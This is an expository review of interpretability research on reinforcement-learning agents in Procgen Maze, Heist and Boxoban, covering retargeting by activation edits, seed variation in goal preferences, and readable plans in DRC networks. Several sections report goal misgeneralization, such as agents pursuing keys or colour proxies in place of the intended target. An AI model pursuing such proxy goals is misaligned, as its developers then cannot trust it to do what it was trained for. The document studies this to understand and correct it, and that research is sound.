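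The group replied that motivation has to be made of simpler operations, none of which will look like motivation by itself. They defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the computation that attracts the mouse to a particular place, which is the cheese's location whenever there is cheese. By this definition, changing the network's representation of the cheese's location changes part of the motivation. They also had some evidence that the channels are not just interchangeable records of a position. Edits to channel 42 had an effect only in certain parts of the maze, and later layers seemed to use that channel differently from channel 55. Each channel might therefore start a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

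The disagreement is partly about words, but it also matters in practice. Someone who can edit only an agent's beliefs has to find a false belief for each behaviour they want. This is easy for "go over there" in a maze, but would be much harder for an instruction like "put the red balls in the blue basket", because no single false belief about the balls would reliably produce that behaviour. Editing the goal itself should work wherever the balls are.

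On the evidence so far, "percept" is the better name for what the channels hold. The network does seek cheese in many mazes, so something after this layer must turn the cheese's position into a direction to walk. Mini and colleagues wrote that they did not yet deeply understand how the later layers used the channels. An internal goal, meaning something researchers could change to redirect the agent, would have to be in those later layers. Maze is a poor game for finding it because there is only one kind of target, which makes changing what the mouse seeks hard to distinguish from changing where it sees cheese. A better test would have several visible objects and an edit that switches the agent from seeking one to seeking another.

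### Heist: several targets in one maze

In Procgen's Heist, the agent has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. For a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, a researcher trained a network with five convolutional layers on Heist for about 800 million steps and saved 60 checkpoints.

The thesis then tested the network in a cross-shaped maze with no locks, where the agent could have gone straight to the gem. The agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time. This is another case of misgeneralization, since the keys had been useful only for opening the way to the gem.

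Unlike the cheese network, this network used mostly the same channels for all the objects, at different strengths. Adding one constant to every activation in a layer was enough to change which object the agent pursued. With +4.8 in the fourth convolutional layer, it pursued the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it pursued the red key 52% of the time. All the objects stayed in view, and the agent could still navigate.

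This is closer to changing a goal than anything in the Maze experiments, because it switches which object the agent pursues without giving it a false location for either. But activations in this network rise as the agent collects keys, so adding a constant may instead make the agent act as if it already had the blue key. The edit would then change the agent's belief about its progress, while the goal would still be "take the next key in the sequence". The constant that sent the agent to the red key is harder to explain this way, because it moves the activations in the opposite direction.

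The thesis proposes that strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit. When the researcher set those activations to zero in part of the maze, the agent stayed away from that part, whichever object was there. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, while most edits that set single channels to chosen values needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile, so the zeroing result is more convincing. But zeroing a region may hide the corridor from the network instead of making it less attractive. Most of the results also come from a single checkpoint, and the details of individual channels changed between checkpoints.

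In both projects, researchers edit activations without fully knowing what later layers do with them. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a later attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a much richer game.

### A network built for easier analysis

Researchers can also change the network so that they can learn more from its weights. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) did this for Procgen agents in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*.

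In an ordinary convolutional network, most layers compute weighted sums of their inputs and then set the negative results to zero. Which results become zero depends on the input, so the weights alone don't give a simple formula for the output. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums and multiplies them together instead. For an input patch x and two sets of weights u and v, the output is:

(u·x)(v·x) = xᵀBx

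Here B is a symmetric matrix built from u and v. Any symmetric matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions fᵢ, each with a weight λᵢ:

xᵀBx = λ₁(f₁·x)² + λ₂(f₂·x)² + …

Suppose a patch has two numbers, a and b, and the two sums are a + b and a − b. The output is their product, a² − b², so it rises with the size of a and falls with the size of b. You can see this from the weights without running the network. Oozeer and colleagues call directions like a and b eigenfilters. Only two eigenfilters affect a single output channel, one positive and one negative, as in this example.

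The bilinear network learned Maze, Heist and two other Procgen games about as well as a comparable ordinary network, and sometimes better. This matters because researchers would learn little about the networks people use by studying an easily analysed one that plays badly.

To find out how the network detects cheese, the researchers trained probes to tell whether one square contained cheese, using 2,000 mazes with cheese there and 2,000 without. They then looked for the eigenfilters in the preceding layer that contributed most to the probe's main direction. One filter responded to many patterns but most strongly to the cheese, and another cancelled the responses to everything else. Together, the two filters formed a cheese detector that the researchers could trace to specific weights.

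The probe is weak evidence about goals. It scored 99.88% on the output of the first convolution, so the cheese is easy to decode almost as soon as the image enters the network. The main direction accounted for only 30% of the variance in the probe's weights, and it took 16 directions to cover 90%, so the clear pair of filters is part of a larger mechanism.

Oozeer and colleagues also removed filters to see which ones the agent needed. Keeping the top two for every channel in all the convolutional layers preserved its full performance on 20 test mazes. With only one per channel, it still solved them but made some wrong moves. When all the filters in the last convolutional layer were removed, it still solved the mazes but took longer. These ablations show that a small part of the weights is enough to solve mazes. But they don't redirect the mouse, so what makes it seek the cheese is as unclear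 here as in the original network.

### What many agents show that one checkpoint can't

All of this internal evidence comes from a handful of networks, and a network retrained from another seed may generalise differently. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 maze agents to measure how much generalisation varies between seeds.

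Ramanauskas and Şimşek started from another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went for the gem, so it seemed to have learned its target's colour rather than its shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that shrinking the images for the agents made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects and used small mazes without dead ends, which also cut a training run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes.

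Their first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seeds. Most had a strong preference for the gem, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When choosing between a green line and the yellow gem, many of the agents preferred the line, so the same training procedure now seemed to produce agents that chose by shape.

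The agents' apparent preference for colour over shape depended largely on which colour grid each agent happened to learn to use. The network receives a picture as three separate grids for red, green and blue. Yellow appears in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either one. If it learns to use the green grid, a green line resembles its old target and a red line is harder to detect. On black backgrounds, 100 new agents split roughly evenly between red and green lines. An agent's choice between those two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how it chose between the yellow gem and the red line. The remaining 44% is unexplained, and some of it may reflect a real response to shape.

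Only one of 512 agents trained to reach a white line both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If 1 agent in 500 has an unusual preference, a researcher who trains five agents with different seeds has about a 1% chance of seeing it, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore warn that a claim about one checkpoint may not hold for an agent retrained with a different seed.

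In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked how an agent's whole training history shapes what it later pursues. They trained 12 agents to reach a single object with a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on one of eight second targets, bringing the total to 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, including some colours and shapes that the agents had never seen.

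Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent with one another. To test whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the choice:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the agent should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. No scores could fit an agent that usually chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were largely coherent even among unfamiliar objects.

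An agent can be coherent without having much of a goal. A network that walks towards whatever most strongly activates its target detector would also produce consistent scores, because each object would activate the detector by a particular amount. The result does rule out agents that behave erratically whenever they meet something new.

The 108 agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Features of the first target stayed attractive after training on the second, even if the second target didn't share them. A feature common to both targets became more attractive. A new feature that appeared alongside a familiar one gained less value than it would have if trained on its own.

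Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It describes an agent with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. In the simplest version, an object's value is the sum of the numbers for its features, and each stage of training raises the target's value until it reaches a fixed level. Say that this level is 4 and everything starts at 0:

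| | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on a red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After further training on a red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When the second stage begins, the red plus is already worth 2 because it is red. It needs only 2 more to reach 4, split equally between red and plus, so plus ends up with 1 instead of the 2 it would have gained without the first stage. Cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. In this example, the agent would prefer the red cross, now worth 5, to its most recent target, the red plus, worth 4. If the stages were reversed, it would prefer the red plus.

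The full model adds a matrix that lets the agent learn some features faster than others and confuse features that look alike. Brown and Young fitted its 57 adjustable values to the behaviour of 298 agents, the original 108 and another 190 whose training included distractors (objects that brought no reward). The model predicted preferences better than any alternative they tried. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order seems to explain only a small part of the differences between agents.

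Shape generally mattered more than colour in Brown and Young's agents, whereas the reverse had seemed true in Langosco and colleagues' agents. The two studies used different networks and object images, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule about what maze agents prefer. Brown and Young also trained each agent from only one seed. A pattern across dozens of agents is unlikely to be due to the seed, but an odd preference in one agent could come from its training history or from chance.

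Neither of these larger studies looked for the mechanisms inside its agents. Mini and colleagues compared the other maze networks only by their behaviour, so the eleven cheese channels have been identified in only one network. With a single checkpoint, researchers can find out what the network represents and what changes when they edit it, but they need many agents to learn how often the same training produces the same preference and which part of the training is responsible.

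## Sokoban: the Boxoban levels and agents whose plans can be read out

Maze agents reveal little about whether a network works out its moves in advance, because a mouse that takes a wrong turn can walk back. In Sokoban, a single mistake can make the level impossible to solve. The player walks around a grid of walls and floor and has to get every box onto a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box in a corner stays there, and if that corner isn't a target, the level is lost.

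Some mistakes are harder to foresee, because avoiding them requires information about what the agent will have to do many moves later. Suppose a corridor has a target at its entrance, with a box right beside it, and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. The agent should first push the near box aside, go in and push the far box onto its target, and then come back for the near one.

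### The Boxoban levels

DeepMind's *boxoban levels* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2018) contains about 1.5 million Sokoban levels. Each level is a 10×10 grid of text characters with four boxes and four targets. The outer squares are always walls, leaving an 8×8 area for play.

| Set | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 900,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Medium | 450,000 | 50,000 | none |
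| Hard | 3,332 levels, not divided | | |

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) describes how the group used its own agents to pick out the harder levels. For the medium set, they trained a small network that solved about 95% of unfiltered levels, even though they erased its memory after every step. They then generated new levels and kept those it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard set, they trained a larger network on a mixture of unfiltered and medium levels until it solved about 85%, then kept 3,332 further medium levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts.

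"Hard" therefore means hard for this kind of network. A level could be in the hard set because it needs a long plan or because its layout is unusual. Agents of the same design are at a disadvantage on these levels, because each level was included only after a similar network failed to solve it.

DeepMind released the Boxoban levels but not the agents. Guez and colleagues link to the levels, some videos and a playable demo, but don't mention any trained weights. When the research organisation FAR AI announced a replication in *Pacing outside the box*, one reader called it "a real shame" that the original had been closed source.

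### The DRC network and the behavioural case for planning

Guez and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to plan without any built-in planning machinery. They called their design DRC, for deep repeated ConvLSTM. An LSTM is a network with a memory that it updates at every step. In a DRC the memory is laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Each number changes according to this rule:

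new memory = f × old memory + i × u

Here u is a proposed new value, i sets how much of it to add, and f sets how much of the old memory to keep. If the old memory is 2, f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and u is 1, the new memory is 2.3. The network calculates f, i and u from the board and from earlier outputs at the same square and its neighbours, so information can spread across the map.

Most later work uses DRC(3,3), which has three of these layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. This repetition gives nine layers of computation per move with three layers' worth of weights. The last layer's output feeds back into the first for the next pass. Each layer can move detailed information one square in every direction, so that information can travel about nine squares per move. A rough summary of the whole board also reaches every square on each pass.

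Guez and colleagues asked whether the network behaved like a planner, without looking at its internals. They reasoned that a planner should handle unfamiliar levels, learn from relatively few examples and do better with more time to compute.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unfiltered test levels. A ResNet, a deep convolutional network without memory, solved 96%, and an agent designed to simulate the future solved 84%. When trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on the levels it had trained on. The gap for a smaller version, DRC(1,1), was 33.5 points. DRC(3,3) had trained only on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by just 3.5 points on levels with seven.

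In a test of the effect of thinking time, trained agents had to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during these steps, but the network kept running. Success on medium levels rose by about 5%. An LSTM whose memory was not laid out like the board did not improve.

The best agent, DRC(9,1), solved 80% of the hard levels. It has nine layers, makes one pass, and was trained on medium levels. A conventional tree search guided by a small DRC solved 94% but took 10 hours, compared with less than 48 minutes for DRC(9,1).

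A planner would be expected to behave this way, but the behavior doesn't establish that the network represents future moves. A reader of *Pacing outside the box* asked whether the extra time might just let the network extract more complex features from the board, as a deeper network would. Answering this question requires access to the network's activations, so two groups trained their own versions.

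### Two networks with the same design

Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues, the FAR AI group, both trained a DRC(3,3) on the 900,000 unfiltered levels. In both versions the agent earns 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, and earns 10 for finishing the level. But their networks differ in ways that affect the results:

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
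|---|---|---|
| Input | 8×8 grid of symbols | 10×10 image, one pixel per square |
| Training steps | 250 million | 2 billion |
| Penalty per step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Can the agent stand still? | Yes | No |
| Unfiltered test levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

Taufeeque and colleagues found DeepMind's original DRC networks hard to replicate. Their DRC(3,3) eventually learned about as fast as DeepMind's, but their DRC(1,1) was less stable. Their DRC(3,3) has 1.29 million parameters, while the original paper lists 2.04 million for the same design. DeepMind's researchers told them that the two networks were comparable in size and that some of the published counts were typographical errors.

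### A map of future pushes

Bush and colleagues expected a network with a map-shaped memory to store its plan as a map too. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to both. The simplest probe reads the 32 memory values at a single square and has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to memorise the answers. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000 from different unfiltered levels.

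They report an F1 score for each of the five possible answers. Averaging these for the network's last layer gives the following macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

| What the probe reads | Agent direction | Box direction |
|---|---|---|
| Network, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Network, 3×3 squares | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Reading the neighbouring squares helps the baseline probes much more than it helps the probes on the network. This suggests that the network keeps the answer for each square at that square.

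The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it uses only nine squares of the board, which leaves out the walls and boxes beyond them. The comparison shows that the network has gathered information from further away and represented it in a form that predicts future pushes.

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of the moves it will make at each future step. They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. With 10,240 weights each, these probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The network therefore seems to store where the boxes will go rather than which move it will make at each step.

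A "plan" here is therefore less than a full sequence of actions. If the map has arrows for two boxes, the arrows don't determine which box the agent will push first. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own work, where the directions for the boxes leave out the order in which the agent pushes them and its walk from one to the next.

### Making the agent take the long way round

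To test whether the network uses this map, Bush and colleagues steered the agent onto the longer of two routes, as described earlier. Their edits marked the squares on the short route "never" and the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. They did this for both the agent's route and a box's route, using 200 levels of each type, made from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. For the agent's route, edits in the last layer succeeded 98.8% of the time.

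Redirecting a box was harder. In the last layer, the edits made the agent push the box along the long route and solve the level 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random vectors. The rates were 56.2% in the first layer and 72.7% in the second, where random vectors succeeded about 31% of the time.

The random vectors' results also varied widely. For the agent's walk in the last layer, they averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 points across five sets, so at least one set must have worked often. One likely reason is that these levels offer only two routes, so anything that steers the agent away from one makes it more likely to take the other.

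Another 200 levels resembled the corridor example above. The agent always sealed the corridor and solved none of them without thinking steps, but solved the vast majority when given them. Bush and colleagues partly reproduced this benefit by editing the agent's memory, for instance by adding the vector for stepping into the corridor at the corridor's entrance.

Here, too, a disturbance might help merely by delaying the first push, which would give the network more time. In the second layer, however, the vector for stepping into the corridor was highly successful, while the vector for pushing the near box aside did no better than random vectors. This is evidence against the delay explanation for at least one kind of edit.

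### Redirecting boxes on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues wanted to test plans on standard puzzles, where an edit can be made at any point and the agent has more than two options. They started by defining a causally represented plan. Let zₜ be the network's state now, and let aₖ be the action that the agent will take in some later situation sₖ. The definition requires a simple model m, such as a linear probe, that meets two conditions:

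- **Prediction:** m can read the later actions from the present state, so aₖ ≈ m(zₜ, sₖ) on average.
- **Causality:** when researchers change zₜ so that m gives a different answer, the agent's later actions change to match.

For example, a probe might predict that the agent will push a box left from a certain square. If researchers edit the network until the probe predicts "up", the agent should push the box up from that square instead.

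Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes on the memory of all three layers at one square. The probes predicted the directions in which the agent and the boxes would move, which box the agent would push next, and which target it would fill next. The researchers trained and tested them on the hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. The box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The researchers report no baseline probes on the raw board, so the tests of causality matter more than the predictive scores.

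For these tests, they made the smallest change to the activations h that would raise the score of a chosen direction to a set value α. If p is the probe's vector for that direction, the change is:

h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − h·p)

Suppose h is (1, 2), p is (2, 0) and α is 10. The score h·p is 2, so it has to rise by 8. The formula changes h to (5, 2), which scores 10. The second activation stays the same because the probe doesn't use it. The intervention also sets the scores of the other directions to zero. Bush and colleagues had added the same vector regardless of the starting score.

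| Probe | Prediction (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average effect is the share of edits after which the agent did what the edited probe predicted. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that box edits seemed to fail when they would have caused an obvious deadlock, such as pushing a box against a wall it would later have to move away from. They added a best-case measure, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works without causing such a deadlock.

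But more tries also mean more chances to succeed. If each of the three tries had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 1 − (1 − 0.493)³ = 87% of the time, slightly more than the 82.5% observed. The same calculation gives about 20%, 16% and 13% for the other three rows, almost exactly the reported figures. The best-case scores are therefore no higher than repeated tries would produce, so they don't show that deadlocks explain the failures. The average of 49.3% is more informative, and it is a strong effect for an edit to one square on a difficult level.

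### Why a readable quantity may have little effect

The probe for the agent's direction predicts well, but editing the representation it reads seldom changes what the agent does. One possible explanation is that the network plans the box pushes first and derives the agent's walk from them. The pushes largely determine the walk, since the agent has to stand to the left of a box to push it right, for instance. A probe could then decode the walk, but editing it would leave the planned pushes unchanged, and the network could derive the original walk again on its next pass.

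Tests on small levels fit this account. In one level, a single box stood next to a target, and the agent could reach the box by two equally good paths. Editing the agent's direction made it take the path the researchers chose. In levels where the boxes had several workable routes, these edits had less influence, and editing the box directions guided the agent better.

An edit can also fail because it changes one square while the rest of the map still holds the old plan. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues forced a roundabout route for four steps. The agent followed it, then switched to a shorter route as soon as they stopped editing. So a low score in the table may mean that the network repaired the edit, not that it never uses the quantity.

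### Thinking time and pacing

Probes also show what changes during the extra thinking steps. In both networks, the probes' predictions become more accurate while the agent stands still, as expected if the network is improving its plan. The improvement takes longer when the relevant information is further away. Bush and colleagues made corridor levels of four lengths and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half of the levels of each length. It needed none for corridors of 2 squares, one for 6, two for 10 and three for 14. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if the extra steps only gave the network a generally better reading of the board.

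Extra thinking time doesn't always help. With six thinking steps, Taufeeque and colleagues' agent solved 6.87% of levels that it had previously failed, but failed 2.23% that it had previously solved. In the newly solved levels, the agent without thinking time had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

This agent can't stand still in normal play. Instead, it sometimes walks in a small loop, returning to the square where the loop began without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and found 13,702 such loops in the medium validation levels, mostly starting in the first five steps. Each step loses the agent 0.1 points, so a three-step delay loses it 0.3 points, ignoring discounting. The delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of the 10-point finishing bonus by more than 3 percentage points.

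They tested whether the agent paces to gain time for planning in several ways:

- Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops.
- When they replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.
- They retrained the network with an option to stand still and varied its cost. When standing still was cheaper than walking, the agent did more of it, while the total time spent in loops or standing still stayed about the same.

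The retraining experiment is the most convincing because it changes the incentive directly and uses three training seeds for each setting. However, the share of levels solved fell from 70% to 60%.

Taufeeque and colleagues also point out that plans improve faster during loops. On hard levels, the box-direction probe's F1 score rose by 0.96 points per step in loops and by 0.60 at matching times outside them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score was 51.1 when loops began, compared with 68.1 at the matching times, leaving more room to improve. In both cases, the remaining gap to 100 shrank by about 2% per step.

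Pacing is "deliberate" only in that training favoured it. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop reached an F1 score of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering "yes", so the network may not separately represent that it is stalling.

### Larger levels and other networks

The DRC's layers can process a board of any size, but its final part, which turns their output into a move, works only for 10×10 boards. Without retraining the layers, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced that part with probes that read the next move at every square, plus a simple formula that combines the probes' outputs. They fitted the formula on 3,000 levels to match the original network's choices, and it matched them 77.9% of the time on medium validation levels.

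They then tried the modified network on a public collection of human-designed puzzles, many with more than four boxes:

| Size of level | Solved |
|---|---|
| No larger than 10×10 | 221 of 486 (45%) |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 (19%) |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 (13%) |

The network failed most of the larger levels, but it also failed more than half of the small ones, so size was not the only obstacle. It did solve a 13×17 level, and it needed 128 thinking steps to solve one puzzle. A network that had memorised patterns for 10×10 boards would be unlikely to do this. In simple zigzag levels, where the agent only had to push boxes along a winding path, it succeeded up to 15×15 and failed on anything larger, however long it had to think. It can also get stuck at the normal size. In one training level, it kept putting two boxes on the same target in turn, removing one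 to make room for the other.

Other networks also contain maps of future pushes. Bush and colleagues found them in DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1), which divide the same nine layers of computation differently. In Taufeeque and colleagues' ResNet, a probe predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5, close to the score for DRC(3,3). A ResNet has no memory, so it has to work out its plan again before every move and can't use thinking steps to improve it. A network can therefore have a readable plan without benefiting from extra time, although DRC networks do benefit.

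### What each group released

FAR AI released almost everything needed to repeat its work. *Trained learned planners* (Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave, 2024) lists weights for DRC(3,3), DRC(1,1) and the ResNet, their training settings and the trained probes, and points to the training and analysis code. FAR AI's *learned-planner* repository has an Apache 2.0 licence and includes checkpoints from five separate DRC(1,1) runs. The group also published optimal solutions to Boxoban levels. A standard search program took up to 15 minutes per level to find them.

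Bush and colleagues describe their agent, probes and interventions in detail, but the main text of their paper doesn't link to weights or code. Someone who wants to study the same kind of network can train one from that description or, more easily, download FAR AI's.

These releases are much better suited to studying plans than goals. In every Boxoban level, the targets look alike and the agent can finish only by pushing boxes onto them. To test for a proxy goal, researchers would first have to train an agent on levels that contain one.

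In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to FAR AI's network and used its weights to trace how the layers build the map of pushes.

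## Sokoban: how the network builds its plan, and whether it searches

Probes can find a map of future pushes in a DRC network, but they don't show how the layers compute it. *Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), also titled *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, uses the weights of FAR AI's network to explain much of how it does this. The findings also bear on whether the network searches among several plans or only improves one.

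### The channels that hold the plan

The network's 96 channels are all maps of the board, though some are shifted by a square or two. The researchers inspected every channel and labelled those whose active squares had a clear meaning:

| Group | Channels | What an active square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in a particular direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in a particular direction |
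| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of two or more such directions |
| Next action | 8 | The move the agent is about to make |
| Objects | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| No label | 21 | Unknown |

The 59 channels in the first three rows are the path channels. You can read the plan for a box from them without a trained probe by starting at the box's square, finding the most active direction there, moving one square that way and repeating.

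Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, which a single map couldn't represent. The network has short-term channels for pushes in roughly the next ten steps and long-term channels for pushes ten to fifty steps away. If one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it, the short-term "right" channel is active there and suppresses the short-term "down" channel, while a long-term "down" channel holds the later push. Once the first box has gone, the suppression ends and the short-term "down" channel becomes active. These channels therefore carry some information about the order of the pushes, which the probes' arrows left out.

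The network derives the agent's walk largely from the box paths. To push a box down, the agent has to start from the square above it. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a square's new activation from that square and its neighbours. One kernel copies a "box down" channel into an "agent down" channel one square higher, and other kernels connect the agent to that square. This supports the earlier suggestion that editing the agent's direction often fails because the network derives the walk from the pushes.

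### How paths grow and compete

Kernels that process the image of the board start short path segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Plan extension kernels then lengthen these segments forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, by at most one square per layer. For example, a box that reaches a target by moving right must come from the square to the target's left, so the channel for "right" becomes active at that square, then one square further left, and so on. The strongest kernels continue a path in a straight line, while weaker ones let it turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's.

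Walls add negative activation, which stops a path from growing through them. The extension kernels pass on negative values just as they pass on positive ones, so when a path runs into a dead end, the negative signal can travel back along the path and erase it.

When two directions are active on the same square, their short-term channels suppress each other, which the researchers call a winner-takes-all mechanism. For illustration, suppose that each update multiplies a direction's strength by 1.2 and subtracts half the strength of its rival. If "down" starts at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5, three updates bring them to 0.43 and −0.06, so "down" wins despite its small initial lead. The long-term channels don't compete this way, so they can store a push planned for later.

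### One box, two routes and a dead end

In one test level, a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are partly visible by the network's second pass through its layers, and "down" and "right" are about equally active at the box. Over the next few passes, the path segments from the box and from the target extend towards each other and turn the corners. By the end of the second step, "down" is dominant at the box's square because the "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more than the "right" channel does. When the researchers set the kernels between these two channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

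A 20×20 level shows what happens when the favoured route is blocked:

1. One path grows forwards from the box and another backwards from the target.
2. The path from the target comes to a junction where it could go straight up or turn left. The straight-line kernels are stronger, so it goes up, and the competition suppresses the turn.
3. It meets a wall, turns, and runs on until it hits a second wall.
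4. That wall produces strong negative activation. The extension kernels carry it back along the path, and the straight route weakens at the junction.
5. The turn to the left now wins. A new path grows from there and joins the one from the box. By step 28 the network has a complete route round the obstacle.

To check that the negative signal caused this, the researchers forced the activations at the second wall to be positive. The network then drew a route straight through the wall. They also ran the test on 512 levels, at moments when part of a path lost more than half its strength just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss 85.1% of the time in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones. They note that negative values in the short-term channels also come from competition between directions and from avoiding deadlocks,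 and they did not filter out those cases.

### Testing the account

To test where the network stores its plan, Taufeeque and colleagues cleared the memory of a group of channels at every step by replacing their activations with what the network would have computed from the previous board and an empty memory. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the share of medium levels solved by 57.6%. The number of channels doesn't explain this, because the drops already mentioned for equal-sized groups were 41.3% for 37 random path channels and 10.5% for the 37 channels that are neither path channels nor unlabelled. But the test removes only memory, so it wouldn't affect a channel that recomputes something vital from the board at every step. The other channels may therefore matter more than the 10.5% drop suggests.

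The labels also predict what edits will do. Editing the box-movement channels changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier box probe. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. All four percentages are best-case scores, so they overstate how often a single edit would work. Edits to the next-action channels worked at least 98.9% of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this reveals little about planning.

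The earlier probes on this network were not compared with a baseline computed from the visible board, and the new study partly provides one. A linear formula that used both visible objects and actual future moves had an average correlation of 0.66 with the activations of the box-movement channels. With visible objects alone, the correlation was 0.21.

The most persuasive test of this account is a repair it suggested. The network solves the 20×20 level above but fails on versions enlarged to 30×30 or 40×40. In the enlarged levels, activation fades as a path gets longer, and the path can't extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. If each extension kept 90% of the signal, for example, 21% would remain after 15 squares and 4% after 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 would raise that 90% to 108%, enough to stop the fading. When the researchers applied this factor to the kernels that update the layers'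 outputs, without retraining, the network solved the 40×40 version. It also solved zigzag levels up to 25×25; its previous limit was 15×15. (The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows a plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.) Scaling all the weights didn't work as well.

Most of the individual kernels that link "box down" channels don't have the ideal pattern, but their average does.

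### Other seeds and earlier checkpoints

To look for the same channels and kernels in the four networks trained from other seeds, the researchers wrote a program that labels a channel if it predicts future moves well enough. The program found between 28 and 38 planning channels in each of the five networks, including the original. On the original network, its labels for box and agent channels matched the manual ones with an F1 score of 73.7%. For the new networks, the comparison covers channels and average weights, but not the effects of removing or editing them. The results are good evidence that this design reliably learns this kind of solution, but they don't extend to other designs.

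Saved checkpoints suggest that the competition between directions develops early. The researchers measured it as

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The score rose from −1 to +1 by 19 million steps, less than 1% of training. They describe this as a sharp transition, but the formula gives +1 whenever "self" is positive and "cross" is negative, however tiny both are. The jump therefore dates a change of sign. The weights themselves kept growing long afterwards. The benefit from extra thinking time took longer to appear, with most of it arriving in the first 70 million steps, as Taufeeque and colleagues had found in 2024.

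### What remains unexplained

The 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter mostly on difficult levels. The researchers call these channels heuristics and are confident that they affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels, but can't say what most of them compute. One square near the corner of a channel they assigned to the combined paths may track either elapsed time or the expected reward.

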